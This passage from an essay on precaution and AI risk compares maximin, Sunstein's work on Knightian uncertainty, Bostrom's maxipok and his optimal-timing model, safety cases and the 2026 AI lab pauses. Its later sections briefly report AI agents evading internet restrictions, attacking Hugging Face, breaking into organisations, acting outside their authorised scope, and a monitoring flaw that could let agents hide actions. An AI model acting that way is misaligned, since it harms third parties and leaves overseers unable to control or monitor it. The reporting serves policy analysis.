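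Maximin can also use up money needed for dangers that are known to be likely. Sunstein imagined a society that faces ten or more possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser dangers with known probabilities of between 1 and 90 percent. If the society has $100 billion and removing any one danger costs $50 billion, following maximin means spending everything on two of the possible catastrophes and doing nothing about an extremely bad event that is 90 percent likely. Its worst case won't have improved, because at least eight of the possible catastrophes remain.

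### Sunstein's four conditions

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) gave a more complete answer to when regulators should use the rule. He called it "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. The abstract printed in the Yale Journal on Regulation has the milder "not a good idea" and adds pandemics to the problems that might tempt regulators to use the rule. The article appeared in the first year of Covid-19, which may explain both changes.

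Sunstein listed four conditions under which the rule becomes attractive: the worst case is very bad and fairly probable; the worst case is highly improbable but so bad that its expected value still justifies eliminating it; the probabilities have a fat tail, the pattern that worried Weitzman; or the regulator faces Knightian uncertainty.

Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas Rawls required all of his to hold together. But when the worst case is probable or has a huge expected value, ordinary cost-benefit analysis also recommends eliminating it, so maximin is only a shortcut to the same answer. Maximin changes the recommendation mainly under Knightian uncertainty, and perhaps with fat tails. Those are also the cases in which Sunstein saw problems with maximin if eliminating the danger is very costly or means giving up very large gains.

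He was particularly concerned about "miracles", meaning small or unknown chances of an extraordinarily good result. A regulator who looks only at the worst case will forbid a technology that might cure most cancers as readily as one that might slightly improve shampoo.

Sunstein expanded the argument into a book, *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), in which he is more favourable to using maximin for the worst disasters. The book seems to have had few early readers among researchers on existential risk. Someone who wrote about it on LessWrong, in a post also titled *Averting Catastrophe*, was surprised to find no mention of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of those researchers publish.

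### Comparing payoffs without probabilities

In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein named artificial intelligence among the problems that may involve this kind of uncertainty. He asked rhetorically on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years was 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

Sunstein first considered ways to avoid the problem, such as treating every outcome as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. He thought this arbitrary, since by assumption nobody has a reason to believe that the outcomes are equally likely. The probabilities also depend on how one lists the outcomes. Someone who lists "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't" gets a 50 percent chance of extinction, but someone who divides survival into nine futures gets 10 percent.

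Break-even analysis is a better way to choose. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say which part of the range is more likely. The government should still adopt the rule, because society gains at least $50 million. By the same reasoning, if a technology does $500 million of harm and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

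This works only because the cost lies outside the range of possible benefits. If the benefits of the cybersecurity rule might be as low as $50 million, the official would have to know something about the odds. If only the two extremes are possible, the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of the $5 billion benefit is above about 1 percent. Sunstein also imagined a case where break-even analysis gives no answer, in which the costs and benefits of a new technology might both run from nothing to $900 billion or far more, and the possible costs include human extinction.

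What remains is to compare the sizes of the outcomes. Sunstein asked how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what one loses by avoiding it. He used an example with these payoffs:

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 10 | −5 |
| Bold option | 15 | −6 |

Under maximin, one takes the cautious option because its worst outcome is −5 and the other option's is −6. Whether that is wise depends on what the numbers represent. If they are small sums of money, it seems foolish to give up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst, but the cautious option looks much better if the step from −5 to −6 is the difference between life and death.

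Sunstein also gave a regulatory example in which allowing a new technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, while banning it would bring neither. Under maximin, the government would ban it to avoid the possible $10 million loss. He thought that in cases like this officials might prefer the opposite rule, maximax, and choose the option with the best possible outcome.

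His comparison needs no probabilities, but the chooser must be able to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. This is often possible for money and deaths but much harder for extinction. Posner's figure for extinction is $600 trillion, while the government's value of a life implies $42 quadrillion, seventy times as much.

Sunstein found some indirect support for the idea that people want protection against terrible outcomes without giving up everything else to get it. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods, most participants chose the highest average provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. They preferred this to the highest average with no minimum and to the best deal for the worst-off. Sunstein offered the experiments only as a hint, and choosing a floor for incomes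 is different from choosing how to handle an unknown danger.

He thought regulators should usually avoid maximin. It makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case, neither offers hugely greater gains, and caution does not cost a great deal. But he also thought strong protective measures were reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He counted artificial intelligence among such risks, and added that if people end up taking too many precautions, "well, so be it".

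That last remark is hard to reconcile with his arsenic example, in which too much precaution might cause almost 30 deaths a year. He could fairly answer that this is tiny compared with a catastrophe if he were weighing one precaution against one catastrophe, but his own example of ten or more hazards shows how quickly such precautions add up. He did not claim to have a formula for the hardest cases, and said that decision theory cannot replace judgement there.

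### Whether every policy implies a probability

All of this assumes that Knightian uncertainty exists. Phillips-Robins argues that it doesn't exist for policymakers, and that they should keep using cost-benefit analysis.

He starts from the economist Milton Friedman's view that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. New Yorkers may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, which they presumably wouldn't do if they thought an attack at all likely.

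Philosophers and statisticians have a more formal version, the Dutch book argument. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI causes a catastrophe this century, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $1.10 to win $1. They can avoid this only by making the two prices add up to $1, as probabilities do.

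Phillips-Robins accepts the objection that nobody has to bet, but argues that it doesn't apply to policies. A government either restricts a technology or lets it go ahead, just as a person at a kerb either crosses the road or doesn't. Doing nothing is also a choice, and society will be worse off if it is the wrong one.

Sunstein's numbers show what is right about this. Assume that the bad outcome is equally likely under both of his options, and call its probability p. The cautious option is then worth 10 − 15p on average and the bold one 15 − 21p. The cautious option is better only if

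10 − 15p > 15 − 21p, which means p > 5/6

Anyone who chooses the cautious option for its average result is therefore acting as if the chance of the bad outcome were above 83 percent. If the bold option's worst outcome were −1,000 instead of −6, the threshold would fall to half of 1 percent. Looking at the size of the outcomes, as Sunstein recommends, shows how improbable a disaster would have to be for the risk to be worth taking.

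Gardiner's gambles work the same way. If you value your life at $10 million, the extra $50 is worth the risk only if the chance of being shot is below about 1 in 200,000. The choice feels obvious even without probabilities because almost nobody would be confident that a stranger's gamble was that safe.

Sunstein agreed with Friedman that one can infer probabilities from what people do, but replied that one can also infer them from how his two Labradors react to a car or a strange noise, and it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. In one of his examples, you draw a ball from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, winning $1,000 if it is blue and paying $1,000 if it is green. Your decision to play may reveal a hunch about the proportions, but nobody can learn from it what the proportions are.

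Both men discuss Elster's example of a political scientist who could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though it would be strange to act on the answer. Phillips-Robins replies that bad estimates are a reason to make better ones, since officials can study a question systematically and anyone who relies on precaution instead is subject to the same biases. This reply is persuasive where research can improve the estimate, as it did for asteroids, but less so for Norway in the year 3000, because even a careful estimate would still be a guess.

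The two positions are closer than they look. Friedman and Phillips-Robins are right that a choice commits the chooser to a view about the odds, but only to the view that the probability is above or below some threshold. Sunstein is right that the evidence may not show which. When the answer is clear from the evidence, the dispute hardly matters. An inexpensive measure against AI risk, for example, can be worth its cost on the estimates of both worried researchers and far more sceptical forecasters. When informed people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a cost-benefit analyst will have to pick a number that many of them reject, and someone following Sunstein will have to make a judgement without one.

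Phillips-Robins also argues that the precautionary principle would be useless even if the uncertainty were real. No policy against pandemics can remove the worst case, so a policymaker who follows maximin has no reason to prefer one policy to another. A policymaker who follows a looser principle has a reason to do something, but no guidance on which of many measures to take or how much to spend. This seems to me his strongest point, since officials spend most of their time choosing between such measures.

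His criticism of Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is weaker. He says only a probability can tell an official where to draw the line, because a 0.01 percent chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 percent chance of a dangerous germ escaping from a laboratory might not. Once officials have such numbers, he thinks, they may as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. But someone can be confident that a risk is above 1 percent without knowing whether it is 2 percent or 30 percent. The risk then passes a threshold of 1 percent, even though the expected loss could vary fifteenfold. Sunstein called this "bounded" uncertainty and thought it much more common in regulation than pure uncertainty, which he agreed was rare.

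Phillips-Robins also uses the example of a drug to show that maximin is too cautious. The drug would save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. A regulator following maximin would have to reject it. Sunstein would reject maximin here too, because the experts have supplied a probability. He dismissed the old objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion because it assumes information about the odds that someone under Knightian uncertainty lacks. He accepted that the objection holds when the odds are known or lie within a narrow range of low probabilities.

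Sunstein contributes much more than Posner to Phillips-Robins's argument. Phillips-Robins credits Sunstein with the point that the strong precautionary principle gives no way to tell whether a risky course is more dangerous than banning it, and he applies this to AI, which might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. This is one of the main objections in the case against precaution. Phillips-Robins uses it to argue for starting with cost-benefit analysis and supporting the numbers with qualitative argument, while Sunstein went on to look for a precautionary principle that would withstand the objection.

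### Bostrom's maxipok

Nick Bostrom had proposed his own rule, "maxipok", in his founding paper of 2002. The rule is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims besides preventing such disasters.

In the same paper Bostrom explained why he did not use maximin. Humanity can never remove every existential risk. For all anyone knows, a change in the physical vacuum began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and will destroy the Earth without warning tomorrow. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever people do. Bostrom concluded that under maximin everybody should start partying as if there were no tomorrow, because options could be compared only by how pleasant they are if extinction is about to happen.

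Phillips-Robins made essentially the same argument about pandemics twenty years later. It is also a problem for Sunstein, because comparing how bad the worst cases are doesn't help when every option has the same one. He can avoid this by comparing only the outcomes that a decision affects. A vacuum collapse is just as likely whether or not governments restrict AI, so they can ignore it and consider extinction caused by AI. But this works only if the restriction would prevent that extinction. If it would only make it less likely, extinction is still the worst case with or without the restriction, and the choice again depends on probabilities.

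Maxipok avoids the problem by using probabilities from the start, though it requires knowing only which option makes disaster less likely. Someone who is sure that a safety measure lowers the risk can favour it without knowing whether the risk falls from 10 percent to 9 or from 1 percent to 0.9. The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about whether an option raises or lowers the overall risk. Delaying AI, for example, may lower the danger from AI but leave humanity longer without its help against pandemics.

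Maxipok also gives no weight to what is given up for a precaution. Suppose one policy gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding existential disaster and leaves people as they are, while another gives an 89.9 percent chance and makes everyone healthy and rich. Someone following maxipok would choose the first. Sunstein's question about what caution gives up would at least be a reason to hesitate, as would Shulman and Thornley's objection that voters will not accept unlimited sacrifice for small reductions in risk.

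Bostrom cannot have taken any of this from Sunstein's work on catastrophic precaution or from Gardiner, because both published in 2006, after he wrote. He knew Rawls, and noted that Rawls's use of maximin for justice was a separate matter. The legal scholars and the existential risk researchers both took maximin from philosophy and economics, and both found that it fails when applied without limits. Bostrom then prioritised the probability of survival, while Sunstein looked for conditions under which one could decide without probabilities.

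### Putting the burden of proof on AI developers

In recent years people arguing about AI have revived the strong precautionary principle, usually without naming it. In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people's abilities. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. The institute's page has shown a count of 71,390 signatures.

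This is strong precaution in the Wingspread sense. Nobody has to prove that superintelligence would be dangerous, and developers may not go ahead until scientists agree that it would be safe. The demand is stricter than Wingspread's in one respect, because even proof of safety would not be enough if the public still objected. It is also much narrower, since it covers only one technology. The possible harms of that technology include human extinction, so the demand meets the requirement Sunstein added in 2006 that the harm be catastrophic.

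Sunstein's paralysis objection applies to a prohibition on superintelligence, but less strongly than to a rule covering every activity. A prohibition also carries risks, including deaths from diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and nobody has shown a broad scientific consensus that prohibition is safe. Supporters therefore need a reason to put the burden of proof on one side only. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, suggests one when it claims that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems without a race to superintelligence. If that is true, a prohibition gives up little, which is close to Rawls's condition about gains.

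In Jones's model, people should accept a much larger risk of extinction if AI would lengthen their lives as well as make them richer. The signatories are asking for a prohibition on superintelligence that can end, which gives up less than a permanent one, but how much less depends on how long scientists would take to agree that it can be built safely. Sunstein's test supports the signatories if ordinary AI can deliver most of the benefits and waiting to see what happens would be reckless, but not if only superintelligence offers the miracles.

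The statement does not mention Rawls, Gardiner or Sunstein. Its signatories address who should bear the burden of proof but do not answer the best-known objection, the argument about paralysis. However, the statement was a single sentence written for tens of thousands of people to sign, so these omissions are poor evidence of what its drafters had read.

A less drastic way to shift the burden is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The paper counts training as part of development, so the burden can fall on a company before the model exists.

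OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026. Its earlier policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), required safeguards once a model was found to have a dangerous capability. A model that reached the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. In September 2026, after one of its agents had got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI set out how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure that this would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before internal use and another before public release.

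This reverses the burden of proof, as Wingspread does, but requires much less proof. A developer must show that a system is safe enough, and may go ahead with some risk remaining. That leaves room to weigh costs, as Sunstein wanted, and OpenAI openly accepts that the requirements slow its releases. The closest parallel in Sunstein's 2002 article is the testing of new drugs before sale, which protects patients from bad drugs but makes them wait for good ones. The difficulty that Phillips-Robins found in Gardiner's threshold also applies here, since judging a system "safe enough" requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody writes down a number.

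A safety case also depends on who judges it. A drug company has to persuade a public regulator, but at OpenAI the reviewers are the company's own staff, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the September incident, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

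Feakins and colleagues trace the idea of a safety case to safety-critical industries, where an operator has to argue that a system is safe before using it. An engineer from one of those industries could have proposed the same rule for AI without having heard of Wingspread or of Sunstein's objection to it.

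## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A safety case concerns whether a system is safe enough on today's evidence. Better evidence may be available next year, so a developer or government also has to decide whether to wait for it. Economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile about thirty years before Sunstein brought their reasoning into the law of precaution.

### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

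In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest later. If the government keeps the trees, it can still sell them in ten years, but it can't get the forest back once they are cut. Arrow and Fisher showed that a small expected gain isn't enough to justify logging, even for a government that doesn't mind risk, because logging also destroys the chance to act on what people learn later. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that an official who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

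Option value is the value of postponing an irreversible choice until more is known. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that costs too much to mine. The purchase may still be sensible, because the owner can start mining if the cost falls.

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies this to regulation. When regulators face an irreversible loss but don't know its size, likelihood or timing, they should pay something now to remain able to prevent it. His main case was climate change. The official projection for 2100 ran from 1.8 to 4.0 degrees of warming, and some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Cutting emissions early keeps the lower end possible while scientists learn how bad the upper end would be.

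Sunstein called this approach "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". The slogans are confusing when applied to AI, because a government that acts early makes developers wait. In both cases the precaution is whatever leaves more choices open.

### Losses on both sides

Sunstein admits that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays drilling in Alaska for five years, nobody will have that oil during those years. A principle that covered all such losses would be useless, so he distinguishes two narrower meanings of irreversibility.

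Sunstein distinguished two senses in which a loss can be irreversible. The first is the loss of an option. Keeping an option open has value, called option value, which justifies spending more on precautions than the expected harm alone would. The second is the loss of something distinctive, such as a species. People may accept some risk to a species in return for money, but they don't regard the two as interchangeable. Sunstein thought that the first sense suited climate change better and that the second suited the extinction of species. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses, but only option value helps with timing, because knowing that a loss would be unlike any other doesn't help an official decide how long to wait.

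Sunstein also warned that money spent on precautions can be impossible to recover. If a country replaces its coal plants and warming then turns out to be mild, it won't get the money back. Waiting therefore has an option value of its own, which an official has to compare with the value of acting early. In 2000 the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that delaying emissions cuts by ten years would cost very little, which favours waiting.

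### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers shows what makes a delay worthwhile. A technology yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous and will cause a loss of 60 in the second period. It can't be withdrawn once deployed. A society that waits gives up the first 10 and decides again at the start of the second period.

| Choice | Expected value |
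|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 60 = 2 |
| Wait, find out whether it is dangerous, and deploy only if it is safe | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and never deploy | 0 |

The danger is the same whether or not waiting teaches the society anything. If the society will know the answer after one period, it should wait, and it should be willing to give up as much as 5 to do so. If waiting teaches it nothing, it should deploy now, because 2 is better than either of the other results.

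Waiting may be better than deploying now even if it brings only imperfect knowledge. If a test never flags a safe technology as dangerous but misses some dangerous ones, waiting is better when the test catches more than two-thirds of the dangerous ones. If researchers can't find out whether the technology is dangerous but can make it safer during the delay, waiting is better once they have lowered the chance of disaster from 30 percent to below about 13 percent.

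Deploying now can also be the better choice in this example. If the chance of danger is below 20 percent, deploying now is better even if waiting would reveal everything, because the benefits lost by waiting exceed the value of the knowledge. If waiting requires equipment that costs 6 and has no other use, the value of waiting falls from 7 to 1, below the value of deploying. And if the society could withdraw the technology before the loss occurred, it should deploy at once, collect the first 10, and continue only if the technology proved safe, which would be worth 17.

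Delay is worthwhile only if it brings knowledge or protection. Someone who proposes a pause in AI development should be able to say which of these the pause will bring and how much.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls policymakers' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than evidence about its risks emerges. If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened or they may no longer have time to prepare.

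The dilemma of whether to act now or wait closely resembles Sunstein's contrast between acting first and learning first. But any regulator of a new drug or chemical has faced the same dilemma, so the resemblance is poor evidence of his influence. The dilemma is also not a full option-value argument, which would require a government to estimate the harm a delay could cause and how much it would learn by waiting.

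Learning is harder with AI than with a redwood forest, because people can learn some things about AI systems only by building and using them. In the example, suppose a trial at a tenth of the full scale yields 1 and reveals whether the technology is dangerous. If a dangerous system can do no harm in the trial, the trial is worth 8, which is better than simply waiting. If a dangerous system could cause the whole loss of 60 even in the trial, the trial is worth −10. Much of the disagreement about releasing AI gradually is about which of these two cases applies.

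### Commitments that depend on capabilities

One response to the dilemma is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped direct large grants to AI safety, described such "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for example, its developer would have to make sure consumers couldn't easily get that help. OpenAI's rules for models that reach its "High" and "Critical" levels have the same form.

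People who disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive can agree on such a commitment, since a company has to take the expensive measures only if those systems arrive. The company spends a little now on tests and plans so that it can act later. This reproduces most of Sunstein's principle, but business planners use options in the same way, so Karnofsky could have reached the idea without reading any legal scholarship. The commitment works only if the tests detect the capability in time and the safeguards are ready by then. A company that hasn't prepared the safeguards must either stop or break its promise.

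In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

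The option-value argument partly supports this. If rivals release equally dangerous systems during the pause, the company's restraint does little to protect the world. But a commitment is supposed to hold even when keeping it hurts the company, and a pause hurts a company most when competition is close. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which can tell outsiders more but don't give anyone time to act on what they learn.

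### The pauses of 2026

Within a few months, companies were pausing anyway. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

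OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, covering training, testing and the use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause offered protection and also produced knowledge, because the company used the time to find and fix flaws in its restricted environments. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, as Reuters reported from the Wall Street Journal, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already learned of this fault from the tests, and withholding the model protected the public from it.

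These pauses show that stopping briefly can accomplish something when the purpose is specific. They are not evidence that anyone had read Arrow and Fisher, because a company can decide to fix a problem it discovers without any theory of irreversible choice.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety protocols. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate on the pace of progress, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In the two-period example, extra time helps only if there is something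 to learn or fix, so the second step depends heavily on the knowledge evaluators would provide in the first. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The most detailed treatment of timing is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, leaving future generations for other work.

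He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine will keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

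(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Next he allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each person has a yearly chance of death m₀, set at 1 in 40, which falls to m₁, or 1 in 1,400, after a successful launch. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. People should keep waiting until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

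p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / p*)

If the launch is delayed by another year, about 1 person in 40 dies before it happens. Some of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the net loss is a little smaller. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research makes the launch safe enough to save more people, on average, than the delay loses.

The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

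| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Short delays are best when research is very slow, because waiting removes little risk, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough to launch. The risk that remains at the best launch date can be very high. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, p* is 18.6 percent, so people should launch while there is still almost a 1-in-5 chance that everyone will die.

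Bostrom then adds other considerations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. Supposing also that life after the launch is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years. If people value each extra year less as their lives get longer, the delay becomes 8.4 years, with a risk at launch of about 21 percent.

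### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people die in the early years of a delay. It assumes a yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom puts the actual toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 1 in 130 of the people alive. He chose the 1 in 40 risk to produce an average of 40 more years of life, but he applied it equally to everyone, whereas most people alive are young and will die decades from now.

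If research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, using the actual death rate in the same equation lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. For a risk that starts at 20 percent, the best delay becomes about ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the ageing of people now alive. The acceptable risk falls by less if life after the launch is also much better, because waiting then harms the people who survive the delay as well as those who die during it. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, it falls from about 25 percent to about 16 percent.

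The reward for success matters almost as much. Bostrom considers a gain of only 20 years of life when he compares launching now with never launching. Putting the same gain into his timing formula, with the original death rate, gives a delay of almost 11 years for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The eight-month answer assumes that superintelligence would almost abolish death from old age.

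### A short pause at the end

In a more realistic version, Bostrom divides the delay into the years before anyone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that.

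Suppose the system is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk in each of those years. The best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. A decision-maker who could also speed up development should skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, because research on the finished system is much more productive. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the advice as pausing only at the very end, if at all, and noted that even this is risky.

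The length of the pause depends largely on Bostrom's assumptions. Most of the delays in this part of the paper are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes that research slows down. He also assumes that the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, and nobody has data to support or refute that. If researchers learned little from the finished system, there would be no reason to hurry to finish it.

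Bostrom comes closest to the economists when he adds safety tests. The system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent risk fails each test 20 percent of the time, so the tests expose very dangerous systems but often pass moderately dangerous ones. The decision-maker launches early if the results are good and waits if they are bad.

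Bostrom compares this with a decision-maker who begins with the same beliefs but gets no test results. In the five-year case, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another case it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The overall gain is never more than 3.6 percent, partly, Bostrom says, because he made the tests weak and infrequent.

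Arrow and Fisher found the value of keeping an option open by comparing the same choice with and without new information. Bostrom cites neither them nor Henry, Sunstein, Posner or Wiener, so he has rederived the argument. He probably didn't need the legal scholars to do this, since this kind of calculation is standard in decision theory and his references include several economic models of growth and risk.

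### Replies to Bostrom

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong mostly criticised the decision to count only people now alive. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The reader added that living people care about what happens after them, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard counting only living people as correct on its own, but thinks it may be one part of a sound morality and is worth working out separately. He also thought that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people.

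The study by Schubert and colleagues found that most people don't think extinction is uniquely bad, though participants still wanted humanity to prevent it. A model that gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes leaves out part of what living people want.

Counting future people can justify a much longer wait. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. It concludes that humanity should wait until another year of research would reduce the danger from AI by no more than the risk from those other dangers over that year. If the other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, and research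 removes 10 percent of the remaining danger from AI each year, humanity should launch when the danger from AI is just under 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and warned that it would be rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept a higher risk.

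Another reader objected to the surgery comparison, since a patient decides for himself, whereas Bostrom's calculation resembles that of a planner choosing for everybody. Bostrom answered that one can work out what is at stake without settling who should decide. But consent matters more here than in a hospital, because one decision would apply to everybody and people's interests differ so much. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and that healthy young people lose less by waiting.

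The case for hurrying would be much weaker if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so it is hard to know how much of the harm from delay people could avoid by other means.

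Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, each time for the same reason. Even if decision-makers are consistent, those in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. If the pause became a permanent ban, it would remove the option to develop AI later, which it was meant to preserve. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. However, the competitor may catch up before the researchers have finished their work.

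## Checking what a precaution may make worse

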